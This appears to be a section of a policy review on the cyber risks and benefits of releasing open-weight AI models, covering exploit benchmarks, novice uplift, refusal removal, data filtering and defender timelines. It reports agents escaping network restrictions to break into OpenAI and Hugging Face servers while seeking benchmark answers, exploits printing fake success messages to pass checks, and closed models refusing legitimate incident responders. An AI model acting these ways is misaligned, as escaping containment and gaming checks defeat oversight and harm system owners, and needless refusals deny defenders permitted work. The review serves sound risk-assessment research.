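In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had three models write exploits for 20 known flaws in Java software, with up to ten rounds of feedback. In 116 of 338 runs, the exploit finished, reported success and passed the automatic checks. The researchers traced what these exploits had done and found that only 65 had reached the flawed code. The other 51 (44 per cent) were false successes. Some contained the expected result, some built their own imitation of the flaw and attacked that, and others printed a success message whatever happened.

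False successes can also change which model looks best. Without hints about the route to the flaw, the open-weight gpt-oss-20b appeared to succeed on 18 of the 20 flaws and GPT-5 on 17. Tracing left gpt-oss-20b with 5 successes and GPT-5 with 9. Even these counts may be too high, because a program can reach flawed code without doing anything harmful with it.

A better check uses proof of success that the program does not control. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) hides a secret on the test machine that a program can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. A second model then reviews the agent's work to see whether the agent used the intended flaw or found an easier way in. An easier way in would serve an attacker just as well, but it would mean that the test had not measured the agent's ability to exploit the intended flaw.

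Checks can also be too strict. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of marking attempts to trigger 344 known flaws in two browser engines and the Linux operating system. The simplest counts any crash as a success. It gave the open-weight Kimi K2.5 credit for 7 flaws in the V8 browser engine, although only 2 of the crashes came from the intended flaw. A stricter, widely used rule requires an attempt to crash the flawed version of the software but not the repaired one. That rule rejected 204 of 464 valid successes, sometimes because the repaired version ended with a harmless error, and it penalised the strongest models most.

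The third method gave a language model the crash records from the flawed, repaired and latest versions of the software. Of the attempts it accepted as successful, 99.1 per cent were valid, and it accepted 97.2 per cent of all the valid attempts. A model's grading therefore seems much more accurate when it has evidence from running the code. But Lee and colleagues only required a crash, which is far short of the control over a program that ExploitBench's top level requires.

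*SmartPoC* (2025), which tests exploits for smart contracts, the programs that run on blockchains, reports a similar result. Experts upheld about 98 per cent of the exploits that it had confirmed by running them. This figure covers only the confirmed exploits, so it doesn't show how many working ones it missed.

The test environment can fail too. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested agents on five pieces of software, including some with flaws that were still secret, so that the agents could not recall a published exploit. The researchers wrote programs to score the results. They had to exclude 34 of 288 records, at least 11 of them because of infrastructure failures. Counting infrastructure failures as agent failures would have understated what the agents could do.

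The results give a reason not to assume that open-weight models rely on published solutions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the open-weight GLM-5.3 averaged 0.593 for its attacks and Kimi K3 0.519, while Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.600. Each average covers only nine or ten combinations of software and instructions, so the small differences mean little.

Isolation can also fail. Heldt and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents, looking for the answers to a benchmark, got past network restrictions and broke into servers belonging to OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The agents had shown that they could attack real systems, but their score on the benchmark would have been meaningless.

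### From the test machine to a real target

An exploit that works on one machine may depend on details that differ on another. Many systems, for example, load software at unpredictable places in memory, which defeats an exploit that relies on something being at a fixed address. Wang and colleagues can switch such defences on and off for each of their 898 flaws. With the standard defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws within two hours, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and the open-weight GLM-5.1 exploited 4. Switching the defences on substantially reduced the success rates, but not to zero.

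Real networks also contain many machines that an exploit won't work on. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) reported that agents did significantly worse when a test network included non-vulnerable machines, because they had to work out which machines to attack. Every agent also failed against the up-to-date defences that companies use. That second result no longer holds for newer models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has completed simulated attacks on a network with antivirus software on every machine. But an evaluator who gives a model only vulnerable targets still doesn't test whether it can work out which machines to attack.

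How much an exploit's reliability matters depends on the attacker. An exploit that fails on 95 per cent of real systems is nearly useless to someone trying to break into one particular company, but it may be very profitable for a criminal who will take any victim and can try it on thousands of machines.

### What novices do with the code

Code that works for an evaluator may not work for a beginner, who has to put it in the right place, run it and understand the result. *Script Kiddie Uplift* tested both the code and people's ability to use it. A script kiddie is a low-skilled attacker who depends on code written by others. The researchers designed eight attack tasks, divided each into small steps that experts had checked, and asked ten models from mid-2025 for help with the steps. The models rarely refused, even though they recognised the safety concerns in a separate test. Most produced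 functionally complete code.

In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with code from a model and some with only the internet. With the code, novices got an estimated 0.88 steps further (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The benefit could therefore be very small or almost two steps, and getting a step further doesn't necessarily mean completing an attack.

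A second analysis calculated the effect for each task and combined the eight results. It estimated a 59 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The confidence interval ran from 46 to 72 per cent, so the result was not statistically significant. The researchers think eight tasks were probably too few to detect the effect. That is plausible, because the group with the code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. Still, the evidence that the code helped is only moderate.

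Weaker participants seemed to benefit most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. Some of this improvement may be regression to the mean, because people who score badly partly through bad luck tend to do better the next time even without help.

### Agents that repair their own code

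An agent can revise its first attempt. RAND's researchers note that an agent can now generate and run scripts on demand, which unskilled attackers used to need more skilled programmers to do. If an evaluator marks only the first output, the result measures something that an attacker with an agent would never have to rely on.

Each success can take a very large number of attempts. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview averaged about 226 model calls per successful exploit, and GPT-5.5 about 257. In SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.5 ran 1,563 tests on V8 to trigger 49 flaws, or about 32 tests per flaw. AISI and Irregular have found that newer models make better use of larger budgets than older ones.

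Repeated attempts help much less if the model is weak. GLM-5, an open-weight model from early 2026, ran 2,017 tests on V8 and triggered only 2 flaws. A bad first output from an open-weight model may therefore be close to a working exploit or may never lead to one, and an evaluator has to let the model continue to find out which. An attacker can also let it continue for as long as their hardware and patience allow, and no developer would notice hundreds of failed attempts.

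Whether the output works as it stands still matters when a failed attempt would alert defenders or crash the target, because the attacker then gets only one chance. An attacker can reduce this risk by testing the output on a copy of the target first. That is easy with a popular browser, which anyone can download, but much harder with a company's internal network, whose software and settings an outsider may not know.

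An agent also needs a reliable way to tell whether it has succeeded. In PoC-Gym, the agents whose programs falsely reported success had up to ten chances to correct them, but they had no reason to continue once a program passed the automatic checks. A novice is less likely to notice such a mistake, so for them the accuracy of the agent's report can matter as much as the quality of the code.

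## Mitigation availability: what still works after the weights are public

When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, any measure that depends on the developer monitoring its use stops working. Some other measures still work, at least partly, and which ones do depends mostly on whether they are applied around the model, in the model itself, or at the systems an attacker might target.

| Place | Examples | After the weights are public |
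|---|---|---|
| Around the model | Filters, request logs, identity checks, usage limits, account bans, withdrawal of the model | Companies that host the model can keep most of them, but private users can leave them out |
| In the model | Trained refusals, gaps in what the model learned, knowledge removed after training | They come with every copy, but users can retrain the copy |
| At the target | Patches, stronger logins, separated networks, detection, backups | They work as before, wherever organisations have them in place |

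### What a release removes

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that businesses may need to add their own safeguards, because a downloaded model lacks the protections built into OpenAI's products. Attackers have no reason to add them. De Gregorio writes that users can also disable watermarks, the hidden signals that identify a model or its output, which makes it harder to trace an attack to a model. Researchers can sometimes work out which model another one descends from by comparing their weights, but this does not stop an attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats the comparison as a way to study how models spread.

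A developer can keep its controls for a while by offering the model as a service before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, but for only eleven days, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* A longer interval would give the developer more time to notice misuse and change its plans. Once the weights are out, the developer can apply what it learns only to its next model.

### Refusal rates and modified copies

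Trained refusals come with the weights, so developers often report how well the refusals work. In OpenAI's tests of known jailbreaks, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers to about 98 per cent of prompts about non-violent crime. On a harder set of longer conversations, the figure for a similar category was 69 per cent.

These numbers describe the model as OpenAI published it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal copy that OpenAI modified to comply with unsafe requests. The copy refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. A high refusal rate on the original is therefore no evidence that a modified copy will refuse anything. According to *Open Technical Problems*, people have already produced thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards disabled, so not every attacker has to modify a model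 themselves.

Refusals may still deter casual users who don't modify the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends that evaluators measure this deterrent effect separately from the inconvenience to legitimate users, and assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the refusals. Open-weight models often refuse few cyber attack tasks even before anyone modifies them. The published gpt-oss never refused a task in OpenAI's cyber tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none in AISI's.

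### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly tested whether the released version refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker might adapt the model for harm.

The researchers therefore adapted the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, once for biology and once for cybersecurity, and did not publish either version. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

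OpenAI judges such results against its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm. In cybersecurity, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed well below High. If the adapted gpt-oss did no better than o3, they could conclude that it was also below High.

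That comparison does not measure marginal risk among open-weight models. For biology, the researchers also tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and found that gpt-oss added little to what these models could already do. They made no such comparison for cybersecurity, so the study cannot show whether gpt-oss helped attackers more than the open-weight models they already used.

The cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges and five simulated networks, four of them easy and one of medium difficulty. On professional-level challenges, the adapted version scored three percentage points below o3 and slightly above the original, though its lead over the original was within the margin of error. No model completed an attack on any of the networks unaided. OpenAI's paper implies that some attempts succeeded when models received hints, but the model card reports that none did.

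Adaptation improved the biology results much more than the cybersecurity results, partly because the original model had refused many biology questions and partly because the adapted version was better at searching the web. Neither change helped much with the cyber tasks, because the original had not refused them and web searches turned up something useful in only 4 per cent of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early.

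The researchers also estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges. They thought this many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching public source code on its own machines, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the adapted versions did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release the model. They call the marginal risk small but, like the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that small steps can add up.

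The scores are out of date, because open-weight models have since completed much harder simulated attacks than the ones that both gpt-oss and o3 failed. Testing an adapted version before release is still useful, though few developers had done it by 2025. *Open Technical Problems*, written that year, said there was no other known case of a developer reporting such tests for a leading open-weight model.

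### Whether a developer's test sets an upper limit

OpenAI's result deserves to be taken seriously as an estimate of what attackers could do in 2025. OpenAI's researchers knew the model better than any outsider and had training methods that most attackers lacked. They tried several other ways of improving the cyber scores, and none added more than four percentage points. OpenAI also showed the work to three outside reviewers: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent.

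OpenAI's model card describes the cyber scores as likely lower bounds, because better software around the model could raise them substantially. Wallace and colleagues add that their specialised data was limited, with plenty of cryptography challenges but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used basic tools, although other researchers had improved results by dividing the work among several agents. OpenAI did not fully adopt a recommendation to use stronger agent software in all its evaluations.

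These gaps matter more as time passes, because the weights of gpt-oss have not changed since August 2025 but the software for running them has. Iozzo's comparison suggests that a better harness might reduce problems such as poor time management and giving up too soon. The original study doesn't show how much today's tools would help gpt-oss.

There is also no agreed list of modifications to test. *Open Technical Problems* reports that safeguards that withstand one form of tampering can fail against another, and that small changes in how testers run an attack can alter the result. A developer's test shows how far at least one capable team got with the methods available at the time, but it can't rule out someone getting further. Repeating the test as tools improve would warn defenders, but too late to change the decision to release the model.

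### Choosing what a model learns

Refusals are a weak barrier because the model keeps the underlying abilities. A more ambitious approach is to keep the model from acquiring those abilities at all, by filtering text about a dangerous subject out of its training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report some of the best evidence that the effect of filtering training data can last. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and some on data without text related to biological threats. They flagged documents by searching for suspicious terms, and in one version of the method a small language model then decided which flagged documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

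The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics but did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. The filtering also withstood attempts to teach the models the missing material, through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner.

O'Brien and colleagues' longest attempts took about 17 hours on two processors, so the computing power required would not stop a serious attacker. They think collecting good training text could be harder, because the research dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to create. Collecting such text may be easier in cybersecurity, where companies and researchers routinely publish detailed accounts of flaws and attacks.

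Results from smaller models are less encouraging for filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They measured how much medical text a model had to study before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. For models of about one billion parameters, they found the following:

| Method | Medical text needed to catch up |
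|---|---|
| Filtering out whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then removing knowledge after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering out individual words or parts of words | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medical knowledge throughout training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression here means interrupting normal training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical text. It made catching up about 20 times harder than filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the text the model had trained on. When Glarou and Jaggi continued well beyond that point, the suppressed model was no better protected on medical questions than the one with individual words filtered out.

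The 0.10 million tokens in this study are not directly comparable to the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' study, because this study measured how well models predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether models could answer difficult biology questions. A model may pick up a subject's vocabulary and style long before it learns the facts.

Scale is another uncertainty, since leading open-weight models are far larger than any of these. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology text from the training data for gpt-oss, a much larger model, and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. Wallace and colleagues nevertheless found no clear loss of biological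 ability when they compared it with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in this way.

Filtering also has to happen before training, when the developer may not know which abilities will turn out to be dangerous. Removing an ability afterwards would be more convenient, but *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested existing methods on harmless examples of factual recall and running code, and found none that met all three of its requirements: that a developer could apply the method after a worrying test result, that it would withstand tampering, and that it would leave other useful skills intact.

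### Whether data filtering would work for hacking

Most of this evidence concerns biology or medicine. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts found in a small share of the training documents. Hacking depends partly on such facts, but also on programming, planning and persistence, which a model learns from a wide range of ordinary material. The failures of gpt-oss were mostly failures of general ability, which is consistent with this. A developer could remove descriptions of attacks from the training data and still produce a model that is good at hacking, while removing most computer code would ruin the model for ordinary users. *Open Technical Problems* lists the overlap between offensive and defensive security as an open question for filtering.

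*Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that security knowledge is not unusually hard to suppress. Its experiments switched off parts of a model's knowledge. On questions the model could originally answer, the effect was similar for cyber and biology, though chemistry differed. Across all questions, the effect on cyber was only 36 per cent of the average effect on biology and chemistry, but the model had known fewer of the cyber answers to begin with, so it had fewer to lose. The experiments tested only knowledge, so they don't show whether a developer could suppress the practical skill of carrying out an attack.

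A model can also use information that was missing from its training data if someone supplies it in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers, the models did well on questions about dangerous biology. Another safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes dangerous material, prevented this in the model as released, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such a passage may not need the model. That is less reassuring for cyber attacks, because an agent can read a description of a flaw and then do the technical work itself.

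### Defences at the target

Defences at the target work whether the attacker uses an open model, a closed model or no model. They are the most dependable mitigations, but the developer cannot put them in place and must rely on thousands of organisations that had no say in the release.

Basic security still makes a large difference. Stronger passwords and a second login check might have stopped the unskilled attacker in GAO's account. However, AISI's Zero Energy range kept out Kimi K3.1 Pro but not OpenAI's newest closed models, so an assessor shouldn't assume the same defences will hold against the next open-weight model.

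Detection helps most when a model needs many attempts, provided the failures leave traces and someone reads the alerts. AI can help spot unusual behaviour on a network, but De Gregorio warns that attackers can design programs to fool such systems and that false alarms can overwhelm the people who respond to them. Detection also misses work the attacker does elsewhere, such as searching for flaws in a downloaded copy of the target's software.

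A patch removes a flaw only on machines where someone installs it. Before that, a developer has to confirm the flaw, write the patch and check that it doesn't break anything. AI can speed up the discovery of flaws without speeding up the later steps, which leaves a longer list of known but unpatched flaws. Publishing a patch can also temporarily help attackers, as when GLM-5.3 built exploits from Firefox patches that had not yet reached users.

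The US government is trying to speed up part of this process. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026 to collect flaws found with AI, check and rank them, and pass them to government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank reports, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

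### Whether the lag gives defenders time

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. AISI argues that defenders can use closed models during this time to find and fix weaknesses, before attackers have similar abilities without the safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences, and AISI considers its results a further reason to do so.

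The argument depends on defenders finishing in time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* analyses a similar case, in which a developer gives selected defenders a model before releasing it to everyone. The early access provides a real head start only if a defender has protection in place before the public release and before attackers obtain an equivalent model some other way. If the chance of each event stays constant over time, the probability of success is:

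Probability = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window. Both rates are per year, so an average wait of six months corresponds to a rate of 2.

Suppose the window is five months and attackers need about a year on average to find a substitute, which is close to the paper's illustrative value. A defender who needs two months on average then has an 82 per cent chance of being protected in time. The chance falls to 48 per cent for a defender who needs six months on average, and to 29 per cent for one who needs a year. The window and the defenders' speeds are invented, but they show that a lag of several months helps an organisation that patches quickly much more than one that takes a year.

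Many organisations are slow to patch, and some systems never receive a patch. A longer lag would not protect a machine that nobody maintains, and Sperisen and colleagues expect unpatched systems to be the ones that novices with agents exploit. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* includes the time defenders typically take to get from access to working protection in its list of unmeasured quantities. Without that figure, nobody can say how much of the lag defenders use.

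Defenders also get access at different times. Well-funded attackers may steal a closed model, imitate it or buy access through intermediaries, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may have none of these options. In the example above, a defender who needs six months on average has a 48 per cent chance of being protected in time. Having to wait three months for access lowers that to about 21 per cent.

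Even defenders with an account can be refused. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with closed models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cites this as an example of filters failing to distinguish investigators from attackers, but cautions that one incident doesn't show that closed models generally fail defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends that providers consider approving incident responders in advance and reviewing their use afterwards, which could reduce the problem.

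Uneven access weakens the case for delaying release most when the main threat is a state or a well-organised criminal group. It matters less when the main threat is opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get a comparable model without safeguards. A public release may give them nearly all of the new capability, so delaying it holds them back even if many defenders use the time poorly.

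## Public benefit: what defenders and others gain from release

A release can help attackers and still be worth making if defenders and other users gain more from it. Developers and governments list many such gains, but researchers have measured few of them.

### The claimed benefits and the evidence for them

Organizations that download a model can run it on their own machines and keep sensitive data there. This matters in cybersecurity because records of an attack often contain passwords and customer data. When Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in in July 2026, no outside model provider saw the records of the attack. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the company then recommended keeping a vetted self-hosted model ready for work that hosted models refuse. Not every organization can run the largest models itself. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors for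 Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital would own.

Users can also adapt the model. *Public Safety*, a chapter of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's (NTIA) 2024 report on open weights, gives the example of Security-BERT, a tool for detecting cyber threats that its makers built by fine-tuning an open model. Tse and colleagues add that people can fine-tune open-weight models for languages that commercial developers neglect. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of open models usually can't see how people use them, so they have less feedback for making improvements.

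A downloaded model remains available for as long as its owner keeps it. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, which Kapoor and colleagues say has made it harder for scientists to reproduce results. Some safety research also needs access to the weights, especially work on how a model represents information internally. Kapoor and colleagues list 11 examples of research that used open models. One of them developed attacks on open models that also worked on closed ones, which is useful to both defenders and attackers. Some studies, such as those tracing a model's bias to its source, need the training data as well as the weights.

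Lower cost is the easiest benefit to quantify. In AISI's tests, running open-weight models cost between about half and a seventieth as much as running the closed models used for comparison. Meta reported that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B for roughly half the price of GPT-4o, though Meta had a commercial interest in that comparison. These running costs don't measure how much security users get for the money.

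There are examples of the other benefits but no totals. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues called the size of the economic benefits "largely undocumented". Linder and colleagues note that defensive value builds up across many ordinary users, which makes it harder to total.

### Comparing benefits with what users already have

The benefit of a release is what users gain over the models they could already use. If a hospital's current open-weight model finds 90 of the 100 outdated programs on its computers and a new one finds 95, the benefit of the new release is finding five more programs. If the hospital could already send its data to a closed model that finds 97, the release might add only privacy and a lower price.

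An assessor has to use the same baseline for benefits and risks. Measuring risk against existing models but benefit against having no model would make almost any release look good, and the reverse would make almost any release look bad.

The baseline also differs between users, because some already have access to stronger closed models. Some of the best-documented defensive results come from these models. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites Mozilla's report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview identified 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of them rated high in severity. A weaker open-weight model would probably have added little for Mozilla, but it could add much more for a volunteer who maintains free software and has no access to Mythos Preview.

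### The marginal-risk framework applied to cyber attacks

Kapoor and colleagues designed their six-step framework partly to settle an argument about evidence. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had warned in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would be too dangerous to release, partly because of cyber attacks. Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to review that warning and to analyze one threat themselves, the automated search for software flaws.

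| Step | Kapoor and colleagues on automated flaw-finding | Their review of Seger and colleagues on cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states search for flaws automatically | Mainly malicious software, in broad terms, with no clear attackers |
| Existing risk | Attackers need only one flaw and already have search tools | No account of how common or harmful such attacks already are |
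| Existing defences | Layers of security, defenders' own searches, and rewards for reporting flaws | Some examples, but little on how well they work |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | No evidence, and no comparison with closed models or the internet |
| Ease of defence | Models can improve defenders' tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems | A brief discussion, with no estimate of how much risk defences would remove |
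| Uncertainty | Assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | Calls the balance between attack and defence tentative, but doesn't analyse it for cybersecurity |

The fourth step is the most important, and it requires choosing a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues gave ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 the same flawed code, and both identified the flaw. In that one case, the open model added nothing to what a closed model already offered. A closed model's developer could in principle have noticed an attacker making this request, but might not have recognised it as misuse, because defenders routinely look for flaws too.

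Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed a study of spear-phishing (deceptive emails written for a particular victim) that didn't analyse whether open models would help such emails get past the protections in email services and operating systems. They stress that these gaps don't make the studies wrong. A study that gives no evidence of marginal risk hasn't shown that the risk is zero.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to fake sexual images of real people and found considerable marginal risk, because users had already fine-tuned open image models to depict particular victims, causing documented harm.

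Their low estimate for flaw-finding is out of date. Open-weight models can write working exploits for a current browser, and at least one account describes skilled attackers using them to search for flaws. The assumption about defenders' access only partly holds, because the best closed models are still ahead but sometimes refuse to help defenders. Developers do use the approach. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, compares a model's cyber risk with that of similar open-weight models. But Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against such baselines.

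### The case for holding some models back

Seger and colleagues agreed that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. They were concerned about future models that could help someone cause mass casualties or disable essential services, and thought the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that level. Because nobody can undo a release, they wanted developers to assess, before publishing a model, what others could turn it into.

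They also questioned whether openness would favour defenders, as it often does with ordinary software. For this they used five factors from earlier work by Shevlane and Dafoe:

- how likely attackers and defenders are to get the knowledge anyway
- how well each side can use it
- how many people would help to find solutions
- whether good solutions exist
- how hard it is to spread them

Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers would probably have found the flaw themselves, a patch normally fixes it, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Flaws in an AI model are harder to fix, and the fixes are harder to distribute. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that openness would favour attackers as models became more capable.

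This reasoning only partly applies to cyber attacks, because much of it concerns flaws in the model itself. If a model finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's developer can fix it with an ordinary patch sent to every user. The reasoning is stronger for equipment that rarely gets updates.

Seger and colleagues also argued that developers could provide many of the benefits in less risky ways. A developer could release a model in stages, let trusted auditors download it privately, or pay people who report safety problems. A public release adds less for a researcher who can get the weights without one, but it would still help a small company that no developer has vetted.

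The worry about capability is more pressing now that open-weight models can complete simulated attacks on company networks. Z.AI followed part of the advice with GLM-5.3. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic still considers GLM-5.3 a major cyber risk because anyone can download and modify it. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the question. The same article quotes Elizabeth Seger, the 2023 paper's first author, who now thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power. That benefit may be large, but there is no common unit for comparing it with the damage from cyber attacks.

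### The US government's position in 2024

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to collect and evaluate evidence and keep the option of restricting some models later. On cyber attacks, NTIA found the marginal risk unclear and likely to depend on the type of attack and the attacker's existing skill. It thought the largest near-term effect might be on phishing and similar deception. It also noted that hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, and that attackers might not bother to switch to AI.

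NTIA expected open models to help with cyber defence, safety research and independent audits, but added that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally. It did not try to calculate the net effect of the risks and benefits. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's view that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

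NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) limits its recommendation to the systems available at the time, so it is poor support for releasing a model in 2026, whose abilities NTIA never considered. Its advice to keep monitoring is still useful, and CAISI now tests some leading open-weight models.

### Whether wide access favours defenders

Whether attackers or defenders gain more is still debated. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders have the advantage because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. Saxe also argues that better models add little for skilled attackers, who can already break into almost any organisation, and points out that AI capable of deceiving people has been widely available for years without transforming attackers' operations.

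Zhang gives more weight to the attacker's old advantage of needing only one working exploit when defenders have to guard against all of them. Because AI tools make mistakes, defenders also can't fully trust them and may be slow to use them in the systems that most need protection.

Saxe's point about skilled attackers is reasonable, but it has little bearing on unskilled ones, who seem to gain the most from agents. Saxe and Zhang disagree mainly about how quickly each side will put the models to use, and there is little data on that. Recent events don't settle it either. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaws that came to light in October 2026 and strained the teams that respond to attacks. Lambert sees that strain as a sign that the system is working, as more people try to fix the internet's software. But reports of flaws can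 rise because defenders, attackers or both are finding more of them, and Lambert connects the wave with AI models in general, not just open-weight ones.

### Attack and repair on secret flaws

Heldt and colleagues tested agents' attacks on five pieces of software without published solutions, then asked agents to repair the same flaws. A repair had to stop the attack without breaking the software. They scored repairs, like attacks, from 0 to 1. The table gives averages across seven combinations of a model and the software that runs it.

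| Environment | Attack score | Repair score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | Repair ahead by 0.167 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | Repair ahead by 0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | Attack ahead by 0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | Attack ahead by 0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | Attack ahead by 0.520 |

Agents scored higher on repair than on attack in two environments, and higher on attack in the other three. Attack scores were 0.164 higher on average, but this average includes two environments where no agent scored anything for repair. The researchers chose software they knew well, so the five environments don't represent software in general. In two separate collections of cryptography tasks, repair scores were higher than attack scores by 0.596 and 0.204.

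The open-weight GLM-5.3 had the highest average repair score of the seven models, 0.315, but that was only about half its attack score. Kimi K3 scored 0.130 for repair, a quarter of its attack score. The gap isn't limited to open-weight models, since the closed Claude Opus 5 scored 0.217 for repair, just over a third of its attack score. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher for repair than for attack, but only because its attack score was 0.044.

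A larger test on 209 published flaws shows the same problem with looking only at the difference between successful attacks and repairs. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 161 attacks and 175 repairs. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired three fewer flaws, but the difference makes it look better for defenders because it succeeded in 40 fewer attacks.

Some repairs also failed under further testing. The researchers examined 524 points at which a defending agent's changes had stopped the original attack. Another attack still worked at 92 of them (about 18 per cent), though some of those repairs were unfinished. In a separate exercise, an attacking agent could read the defender's changes and respond. It won 115 of 117 rounds, but a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the repair broke the software. The researchers checked only five rounds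 in detail, so nobody knows how many wins came from a new attack.

### Why the scores don't count harm

Attack and repair scores don't measure harm caused or prevented. A model that scores 0.6 on attacks wouldn't necessarily cause twice as much harm as one that scores 0.3, because harm also requires someone to choose a real target, get past its defences and do something damaging there. A repair prevents harm only if users install it and an attacker would otherwise have used the flaw. The two scores also have different criteria, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a net benefit.

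Attackers can also change methods, so repairing one flaw may simply lead them to use another flaw or a stolen password. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Verizon report in which attackers got in through software flaws in 20 per cent of breaches and through stolen login details in 22 per cent.

The work between finding a flaw and delivering a fix limits how much a cheaper model can help. Pesoli and colleagues express the cost of each accepted fix as:

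Cost per accepted fix = (generating reports + checking them + preparing fixes + maintainers' review and release) / number of genuine flaws

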